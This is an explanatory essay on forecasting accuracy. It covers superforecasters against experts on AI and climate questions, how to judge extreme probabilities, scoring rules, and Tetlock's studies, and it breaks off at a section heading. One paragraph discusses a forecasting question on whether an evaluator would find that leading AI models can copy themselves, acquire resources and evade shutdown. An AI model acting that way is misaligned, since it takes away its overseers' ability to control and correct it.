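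By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

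In all six cases, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which could explain both results. This made them less accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, and more accurate on climate technology, which barely advanced. If that tendency does explain both results, the AI results are weak evidence that the experts understood AI better, because people who expect more from every technology would have produced the same pattern.

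### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were nearly equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. For comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

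The tournament could also show how well experts forecast outside their field. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* distinguishes domain experts from non-domain experts and from people who study existential risk in general. The institute's accuracy summary gives no separate score for the non-domain experts. If they are among the groups it compared, they were at most 0.18 standard deviations from the best. Non-domain experts, such as biologists forecasting AI, would then have done about as well as domain experts on average over these questions, but that average could hide a large gap on AI and an opposite one on another subject.

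Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have missed all four AI results, but it did well overall because few questions had results like these. A set of questions like this is a weak test of whether a forecaster can foresee sudden change.

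Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat extending the trend. On this record, a policymaker in 2022 would have lost little accuracy by ignoring both groups and asking an analyst to extend the trends, but only on questions with past data, which excludes events such as a first gold medal.

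### What the gold medal can and cannot show

The Olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer, so we can score it directly:

| | Stated chance | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |

The Brier scores are close because both groups gave the event a very low probability. The log scores are further apart because the experts' probability was nearly four times the superforecasters'.

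This doesn't show that the experts are better forecasters. If the true chance in 2022 was exactly 2.3%, the superforecasters' answer was perfect, but they would still have scored worse than the experts in the 2.3% of cases where AI won gold. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored better, with a Brier score of 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007, and the comparison would probably have received little attention.

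More questions of this kind would settle the matter only slowly. Imagine a long series of independent events that each have an 8.6% chance. One group always says 8.6% and the other always says 2.3%. The average advantage of the first group in log score is

0.086 × ln(0.086 / 0.023) + 0.914 × ln(0.914 / 0.977) ≈ 0.05 per question

Evidence of 20 to 1 in favour of the first group requires a total advantage of ln(20), or about 3. Reaching that total takes nearly 60 questions on average, even though the first group's probabilities are right and the second group's are almost four times too low.

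The tournament's four AI results of this sort weren't independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models raised scores on mathematics, academic knowledge and reading at the same time. If we treat the results as separate yes-or-no events and multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities, the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four followed from one surprise, the evidence is closer to that from a single question, where the ratios range from about 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1. The truth is probably nearer the lower end. A reader who already had good reasons to trust superforecasters on AI should trust them somewhat less after these results, but has no reason to stop listening to them.

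### Forecasts from the past year

Forecasts from LEAP, the institute's newer panel, have begun to resolve too. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, its experts forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the question will now resolve at 33% or higher.

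The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set had only 15. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the model solved about three more than they expected. The forecast was still too low, but each problem moves the score by almost seven percentage points, so the set is too small to measure the error well.

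The other near-term test is the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, which METR calls a time horizon. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which passed the public's median but was 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 below the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of the year remained, and the final error depends on the best result by December 31. The survey was open until May 11, so the last panelists to answer could have seen the new measurement.

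Superforecasters gave the highest forecast here, although they had been the most pessimistic group about AI benchmarks in 2022. They may have learned from those misses. But the two panels had different members, and the gap between the forecasts is only a tenth of an hour, so I wouldn't conclude much from it.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

These misses were all underestimates, and they were not the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in the AI benchmark forecasts that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. On MATH, the actual result was at the far upper end of what they had thought possible.

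People who expect AI soon have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, most of whom the newsletter AI Digest had recruited through its own readers and followers. Half of them expected HLMI, machines that can do every task, by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Subject | Median forecast | Result |
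|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Among these respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The group as a whole did worse on the survey's other questions. For example, they gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and other weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

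The direction of error depends on who was forecasting and when. The few predictions of human-level AI from before 1980 in AI Impacts' dataset probably gave earlier dates than later predictions did. The researchers of 2016 got the overall pace about right, and most groups since 2021 have underestimated progress on benchmarks. Halving the predicted time to every milestone in the 2016 forecasts would have made them less accurate.

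Underestimates of AI progress also show up sooner than overestimates. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can turn out too low as early as January, but nobody can know it was too high until the year is over. A question about the year of AI's first gold medal closes only when AI wins one. If 100 milestones each have an even chance of happening by 2030 and 20 have happened by 2026, all 20 closed questions will be early arrivals, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. To avoid this bias, a scorer has to include the milestones that have not happened yet, as Levermore did. The bias doesn't account for the XPT's results on MATH and MMLU, which had a fixed date, but it is a reason to wait before treating LEAP's first surprises as a pattern.

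### From three years ahead to fifty

In the XPT, the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. To see whether short-run accuracy could help decide whom to believe about the longer run, the institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

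This result is a problem for anyone who dismisses one side as bad forecasters. People who expect disaster were about as accurate as people who don't. But the test was also a weak one, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. Luck shrinks a correlation in a predictable way:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15, which is hard to detect with fewer than 169 people. So a modest link between skill and risk estimates could exist without appearing in the data.

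The XPT report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. If two people give the same forecast for 2025, the result cannot show which of them is right about 2100. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues likewise found that people who saw a high risk from AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast.

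The institute later looked for short-run questions on which the two sides would disagree. Its research director described this work in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The project brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and another that put it at 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, proposed questions that would resolve by 2030, and said how each answer would change their minds. The best single question was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point, which the Forecasting Research Institute puts at roughly 5% of the disagreement.

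One of these questions shows why the figure is so low. The question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance. Their expected upward shift was therefore 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.009 percentage points. The question could still matter a great deal, because a yes would raise their estimate tenfold.

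The two groups hardly differed on AI capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Most of their dispute was about how soon things could go wrong and how well societies would respond, and a forecaster's accuracy in predicting MATH or MMLU results doesn't measure their knowledge of either question.

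Short-run results are more useful for judging a timeline forecast when the forecaster reached the date by extending a measured trend. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 because the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months would have to revise that date if the length doubled every four. The same result need not change a 2050 forecast based on the expectation that robots will be slow to learn plumbing. It therefore helps to know forecasters' reasons before using a recent score to judge their distant dates.

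Long-run answers can also be too unstable to test this way. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and 74.8% by 2100. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, and superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions differ, and more people answered the second question. Still, a reader can't tell from a good score on short-run questions which of these figures to use.

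Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already named slow feedback and the lack of good stand-ins for long-run outcomes as the main obstacles. The XPT tried using participants' skill at predicting each other's forecasts as a stand-in. Those who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, or they may only have held typical views and assumed that others shared them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which fits the second explanation.

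The next substantial evidence will come in 2030, when another set of XPT questions resolves and the institute can check whether the forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. One of the questions is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, but only five domain experts answered, so their median is a single expert's forecast.

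## When extreme probabilities are a sign of overconfidence

An extreme probability, one below 5% or above 95%, can be justified, because many events are rare and many others are nearly certain. According to Metaculus' FAQ, forecasters can predict the timing of an eclipse with about 99.9% confidence, but nobody can predict a coin flip. Someone who gave 50% for both would be ignoring what astronomers know. A forecaster is overconfident only if their probability is closer to 0% or 100% than their knowledge supports, and readers usually can't inspect that knowledge.

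### What justified extremes do to a score

The Brier score splits into parts that show when an extreme probability helps. Take all of a person's forecasts and group them by stated probability, so that every 80% forecast goes into the same group. For each group, let w be its share of all the forecasts, p the stated probability and q the share of its events that happened. An event that happens adds (p − 1)² to the score and one that doesn't adds p², so the group's average is

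q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Let b be the base rate across all the forecasts. Averaging over the groups and rearranging, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

Average Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σw(q − b)² + Σw(p − q)²

The base-rate term, b(1 − b), is the score of someone who states the base rate every time, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The discrimination term, Σw(q − b)², lowers the score. The calibration term, Σw(p − q)², raises it unless the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, in which case the term is zero. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) attributes this decomposition to Murphy (1973) and adds that a forecast is useful only if discrimination lowers the score by more than miscalibration raises it.

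Dina, another invented forecaster, knows more than Anna, Ben and Carla, who forecast 100 events of which 20 happened. She forecasts 1,000 similar events, giving 99% to 200 of them, of which 198 happen, and 0.25% to the other 800, of which 2 happen.

| Forecaster | Base-rate term | Discrimination (subtract) | Calibration (add) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (20% for everything) | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
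| Ben (80% or 5%) | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Carla (99% or 1%) | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.0085 | 0.079 |
| Dina (99% or 0.25%) | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.004 |

Carla's 99% forecasts don't make her any better than Ben at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Dina also says 99%, but 99% of those events happen. If Dina softened her probabilities to Ben's 80% and 5% out of modesty, her score would worsen, more than tripling to 0.013. A perfect score of zero requires saying 0% or 100% every time and always being right. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) notes that this would require knowing the future.

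*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the same split works for the log score and every other score on which forecasters get their best expected result only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

### How long a record it takes

To tell a Dina from a Carla, a reader needs to know how often their 99% forecasts come true. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to ten unrelated events and one of them doesn't happen. Perhaps 99% of such events do happen and she was unlucky, or perhaps only 90% do. The miss favours 90% over 99% by

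(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.99⁹ × 0.01) ≈ 4.2 to 1

That is moderate evidence. A reader who had thought her hit rate was three times as likely to be 99% as 90% would now lean only slightly towards 90%.

If all ten events happen, the evidence favours a true hit rate of 99% over one of 90% by (0.99 / 0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1. This is weak evidence, because a forecaster with a true hit rate of 90% gets ten out of ten about 35% of the time, so many overconfident people have a perfect short record.

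Another approach is to ask how many correct predictions in a row would rule out a given error rate. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 correct predictions in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, just below the usual statistical cut-off of 5%.

| Error rate to rule out | Straight hits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that the public record of scored forecasts made more than about a year ahead is limited. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance of something happening by 2045 is asking readers to trust a 1% error rate that no record of similar forecasts could have confirmed yet.

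The calculations also assume that the events are unrelated, and one person's forecasts about AI rarely are. Suppose someone derives ten forecasts from the thesis that current methods will soon stop improving. In the extreme case, all ten come true if the thesis is right and none does if it is wrong. Ten hits then favour a 99% chance of being right over a 90% chance by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 / 0.9), because they are one test counted ten times. Ten misses would also count as one, and would favour 90% over 99% by 10 to 1 (0.1 / 0.01). The same applies to an enthusiast who derives every forecast from the thesis that current methods will keep improving.

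### When the argument may be wrong

Most extreme forecasts about AI come with an argument instead of a long record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a flaw its authors missed. With X for the event and A for a sound argument, the overall probability is

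P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The formula works the same way near 100%. Suppose an argument implies that an event is 99.9% likely, the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and without it the chances would be even:

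0.999 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.949

The forecaster should say about 95%. Raising the argument's conclusion from 99.9% to 99.9999% would barely change this, since the total can't exceed 95% until the argument itself becomes more reliable. The same reasoning applies to sceptical forecasts, such as the one in the title of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). A reader who thinks that paper's argument is 90% likely to be sound, and would say 20% if it weren't, should forecast nearly 3%.

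Ord and his co-authors estimate how reliable an argument is by dividing it into theory, model and calculation, each of which can fail. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory did not include radioactive heating, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the decay of one of the particles involved, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

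A timeline forecast has the same layers. Its theory might be that an AI system able to finish long software tasks can soon learn other office work. Its model might be a curve fitted to past results, and its calculation the date at which the curve reaches some level. If the theory is 95% likely to hold, the model 96% likely given the theory, and the calculation 99% likely given both, the whole argument is about 90% likely to hold.

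Even 90% may be too much confidence to place in an argument about two decades of AI progress. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results had errors, largely from rounding and copying, and audits that found errors in around 88% of working spreadsheets. Most such errors don't change the conclusion, but the mistaken 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert AI predictions also began with a spreadsheet. More importantly, Kelvin was applying well-tested physics, and there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop.

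Physicists' safety estimates show that a stated probability can be far more extreme than the argument for it justifies. An influential analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known beforehand that the mistake was harmless.

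*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Together these give a probability of 10⁻¹³, which is tiny but still 10²⁷ times larger than his figure.

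One objection is that an undetected flaw in an argument could make its estimate too high as easily as too low. Ord and his co-authors accept this for moderate probabilities, where the correction is small. But when an argument yields one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, and when it yields 99.9%, most other values are lower. The co-authors also accept that their own paper may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% raises the overall estimate about a hundredfold.

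The hardest number to choose is the probability that a claim is true if the argument for it fails, and 50% is often the wrong choice. For example, someone may argue that no government will nationalise a large AI company next month. Even if the argument is bad, the claim still has close to a 99% chance of being true, because governments rarely nationalise large companies. A possible flaw matters most when the argument is the only reason for an extreme probability.

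### Why the most extreme forecaster is usually too extreme

The forecasts that readers see are rarely a random sample. Suppose 100 people study the same question, the evidence supports 80%, and each makes a random error in judging it. These errors are easier to measure in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 98% and the lowest about 25%. A journalist who wants a striking quote will call one of the two people who gave those estimates, even though neither knows anything the others don't.

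Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, give the example of a student who leaves a test feeling that she got everything right. She should estimate her score to be lower than that, because an unusually good impression is probably in part a mistake. A reader can likewise move an unusually confident forecast towards the group's average, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread between forecasters comes from noise.

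If half of the variance is noise and the average forecast is 50%, the correction halves the log-odds, which means taking the square root of the odds. A forecast of 99% has odds of 99 to 1. The square root of 99 is about 10, so the corrected forecast has odds of about 10 to 1, or about 91%.

| Share of the variance that reflects real knowledge | What a 99% forecast becomes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
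| 75% | 97% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 25% | 76% |

The correction moves a forecast towards the group's average, which may not be 50%. If the average is 90%, halving the distance in log-odds lowers a 99% forecast only to about 97%. Readers don't need to correct for selection if they chose the forecaster for another reason, such as a good record, before learning the forecast. A forecaster may also be the most extreme in the group because she has seen data the others haven't, in which case the average should move towards her forecast.

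### How sure people are in experiments

Psychologists call the relevant kind of overconfidence overprecision, which means being too sure that one's answer is right or close to right. Moore and Healy distinguish it from overestimation, where people think they did better than they actually did, and overplacement, where they wrongly think they did better than others.

Moore and Healy measured all three in 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. The students gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned most by reporting their honest beliefs. Moore and Healy then found the range of scores that came closest to containing 90% of each student's probability. On average, these ranges held 90.5% of the probability but contained the actual score only 73.1% of the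 time, so scores fell outside them almost three times as often as the students expected.

Students' ranges were worst before they had seen the quiz, when only 55.1% contained the actual score. After they took it, but before they learned the answers, 85.6% did. Knowledge of the subject reduced overprecision but didn't eliminate it. Students also had some sense of what they didn't know, since those with less accurate estimates tended to give wider ranges.

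On the hard quizzes, the students underrated themselves compared with other people, but their ranges were still too narrow. So a forecaster who readily admits that others know more may still be overprecise.

These students did better than most people in such studies. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. They explain that people put too much probability near their favoured answer, and so underestimate the chance that the truth lies far from it.

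In AI timelines, a range that is too narrow produces extreme probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both give 2040 as their central date for AGI, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve. The one with a standard deviation of six years would put the chance of AGI by 2045 at about 80%, and the one with a standard deviation of three years would put it at about 95%.

*Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2019) reports ten studies in which people predicted things like sports results. Asking people to give probabilities for every possible outcome usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. This surprised the researchers, since the exercise should make people think about unlikely outcomes. A detailed probability curve for the arrival of AGI is therefore no evidence that its author has thought hard about being wrong.

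Professional economic forecasters show a similar bias at longer range. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) examines answers from 1982 to 2022 in a long-running survey of US forecasters. For growth and inflation one to two years ahead, their squared errors were two to four times as large as their stated uncertainty implied, so their ranges should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. For horizons of less than a year, they were slightly too cautious. The margins of error are large, and the evidence of overconfidence about inflation is weak. A Berkeley study of the same survey, summarised in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), found that the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time.

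Overconfidence may not be a fixed trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2024), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, compared the same people on baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable across these tasks. Overprecision might be, but this depended on how the researchers measured it. Someone's overconfidence on one subject is therefore only limited evidence about their forecasts on another.

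### Prices and forecasts near 0 and 1

Betting platforms offer far more data on extreme probabilities than any experiment does. On Polymarket, a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 95 cents implies roughly a 95% chance. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Contracts bought at 90 cents or more paid out 0.82 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Those bought below 10 cents paid out 0.23 points less often, although that gap is within the margin of error.

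Polymarket's prices for likely outcomes were slightly too low, the opposite of what experiments find in individuals. Racetrack betting shows the same pattern. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overrated outsiders and underrated favourites. Prices combine many people's bets, including those of people who enjoy long shots, so they can't show how often an individual's 97% forecasts come true.

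The result for cheap contracts also shows that related forecasts are hard to count. Polymarket lists a separate contract for each candidate in an election, for example. Buying below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract equal weight, but gained 4.1% when they first grouped contracts on the same event. Even with hundreds of millions of trades, whether these purchases made or lost money on average depended on whether related contracts counted as one case or several.

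The timing of a forecast also matters. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, partly because forecasts drift to 1% or 99% once the answer becomes obvious. A forecaster can build an excellent record at 99% by waiting until then. But late forecasts are not always reliable. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that prices for sports contracts on Kalshi, an American exchange, matched outcomes almost perfectly in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them near the end.

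Some platforms reward exaggeration. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the time a question is open, and no chance afterwards. The platform averages a forecaster's scores over the time the question is open. If the event happens, the question closes and the early forecast counts in full. If it doesn't, the forecaster correctly says 0% for the second half, and averaging the two halves the penalty for the early forecast. A forecaster who believes 60% therefore gets the best expected score by answering 75% in the first half.

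### When high confidence is right

Readers who distrust extreme probabilities may start pulling every forecast towards 50%, which is also an error. If a forecaster's knowledge supports 99% and she says 90%, her expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0081, exactly as much as if her knowledge supported 90% and she said 99%. Her expected log score gets worse by 0.07 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Overcautious forecasts can also lead to bad decisions. A government that hears 10% when the evidence supports 1% may spend heavily on a remote danger and neglect a more likely one.

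Market prices can also be too close to 50%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that in Kalshi's political markets, this underconfidence was greater for larger trades.

High confidence can be justified when an outcome can happen in many ways. Suppose each of ten AI companies has a 30% chance of having a valuable model stolen by 2030. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A forecaster can therefore be very sure that a theft will happen without being sure that any particular company will be hit.

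That calculation depends heavily on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that thieves find a weakness all ten companies share. Each company's risk is 55% if they do and 5% if they don't. The average is still 30%, but the chance of at least one theft falls to about 70%. Forecasters who cite many routes to an outcome should be able to say what would block several of them at once.

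A detailed story has the opposite structure, because every step has to happen. If five independent steps each have a 90% chance, the chance of all five is 59%. On Kalshi, bets that several teams will all win cost more than the product of the prices of the separate bets, and the excess grows with the number of teams. Bettors pay this excess, but Moshrefi attributes it to a markup on combined bets, so it may be weak evidence of what they believe.

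Independent arguments for the same conclusion also justify more confidence together than any one does alone. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is only a 1% chance that both fail, and the 95% from the earlier example rises to about 99.4%. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gives three such arguments. First, any black holes would evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they cannot do. Third, if that reasoning also fails, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

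People can also supply independent support. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* explains that when ten advisers each say 70%, the right conclusion depends on whether they drew on different evidence. Two extrapolations from the same benchmark results add much less support than two arguments from separate evidence, even if the extrapolations' charts look different.

### Testing someone who is always sure

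Some commentators give extreme probabilities on question after question. The most direct test is to compare the number of misses their probabilities imply with the number they actually had. Forty forecasts at 97% imply about 1.2 misses. If the probabilities were right and the events unrelated, six or more misses would happen in fewer than one in 500 such records. The forecasts must have been recorded before the outcomes were known, and the list should include those the person no longer mentions. Grouping them by underlying thesis also helps, since twelve forecasts from one thesis may amount to little more than one test.

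A record with no middling probabilities is a warning sign when the questions differ in difficulty, so Dina's extreme probabilities would be easier to believe if she sometimes said 60%. Even Moore and Healy's students gave wider ranges when they knew less. Someone who is 97% sure about both next month's model releases and unemployment in 2040 is probably reporting a general attitude. Tetlock found that confident experts who explain everything with one big theory tend to forecast worse.

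A reader can also ask what the forecaster would believe if their main argument were wrong. A good answer gives a probability and a reason for it, such as a base rate or a separate line of evidence. If the forecaster replies that the argument can't be wrong, they have left out the term in Ord's formula for the possibility that it is, and the reader has to estimate that term.

A forecaster's reaction to past misses is also informative. Moore and Schatz, in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, start from the idea that overconfident people should be surprised at how often they are wrong. Someone who gave an event 99% and then saw it fail to happen has seen a result they said would occur one time in a hundred. If they weren't surprised, or immediately explain why the miss hardly counts, they probably never meant the 99% as a real probability.

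Readers often can't find any of this out. If a forecaster has no scored record and bases a 99% claim on a single argument, it is reasonable to replace the 99% with a figure between 90% and 95%, unless a strong base rate supports the original. Correcting once because the argument may be flawed and again because the forecaster was singled out for an extreme forecast would overcorrect, since a flawed argument is often why that forecast was the most extreme.

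## Specialists against generalists in studies outside AI

In the best-known test of specialists as forecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about elections, wars and economies for almost 20 years. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), describe the participants as some 280 anonymous economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to *the dismal performance* (2010), 96% of them had postgraduate training.

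Most questions had three possible outcomes. Jason Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of a government that might keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes to show how likely they thought each was. Some accounts count about 28,000 predictions and others 82,361, probably because a question with three outcomes yields three probabilities.

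Participants answered questions inside and outside their own field, so each could be a specialist on one topic and a generalist on another. Specialists did only about as well as generalists. They also overestimated the chance of rare events more than generalists did, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that extra knowledge stops improving political forecasts at roughly the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. But the generalists were also highly educated professionals, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can forecast as well as a specialist.

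### Did the experts do no better than chance?

Gardner and Tetlock put the average expert slightly ahead of random guessing, but many people remember the book for a harsher claim. The science writer Jonah Lehrer told readers that the experts picked the right answer less than 33% of the time, so a chimp throwing darts would have beaten most of them. Tetlock and colleagues later complained that reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

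An expert can also know more than the chimp and still get a worse score. On a question with three outcomes, the chimp gives each a one-in-three chance, for an average Brier score of 0.222. Suppose an expert picks the right outcome half the time, well above chance, but always gives her pick 100%. Her average score is 0.333, much worse than the chimp's. If she gave her pick 50% and the other two outcomes 25% each, she would average 0.208 and beat the chimp. Tetlock calls serious overconfidence his book's major finding in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

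The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires Tetlock's book, argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that its questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". In *Tackling Tetlock*, he explains that they were hard for experts because Tetlock avoided questions that experts would find too obvious. A political scientist would be bored by a list of questions such as whether Switzerland will still hold elections in five years, but she would do very well on them.

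The questions were easy for the chimp, which guesses at random, because Tetlock had already sorted the possible answers into sensible ranges. One question was whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Someone who knows no economics might guess 20% if free to pick any number, but even a random choice among these ranges is reasonable.

Caplan also points to the book's one major comparison with lay people, in which psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, and worse than the chimp. Together with the results for outsiders, this suggests that general knowledge of politics improves forecasts a lot, while specialising further adds little.

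On average, the experts did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, and Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Such models need a long series of past data, which exists for inflation but not for many of the questions people most want to ask an expert.

### Experts with one big theory

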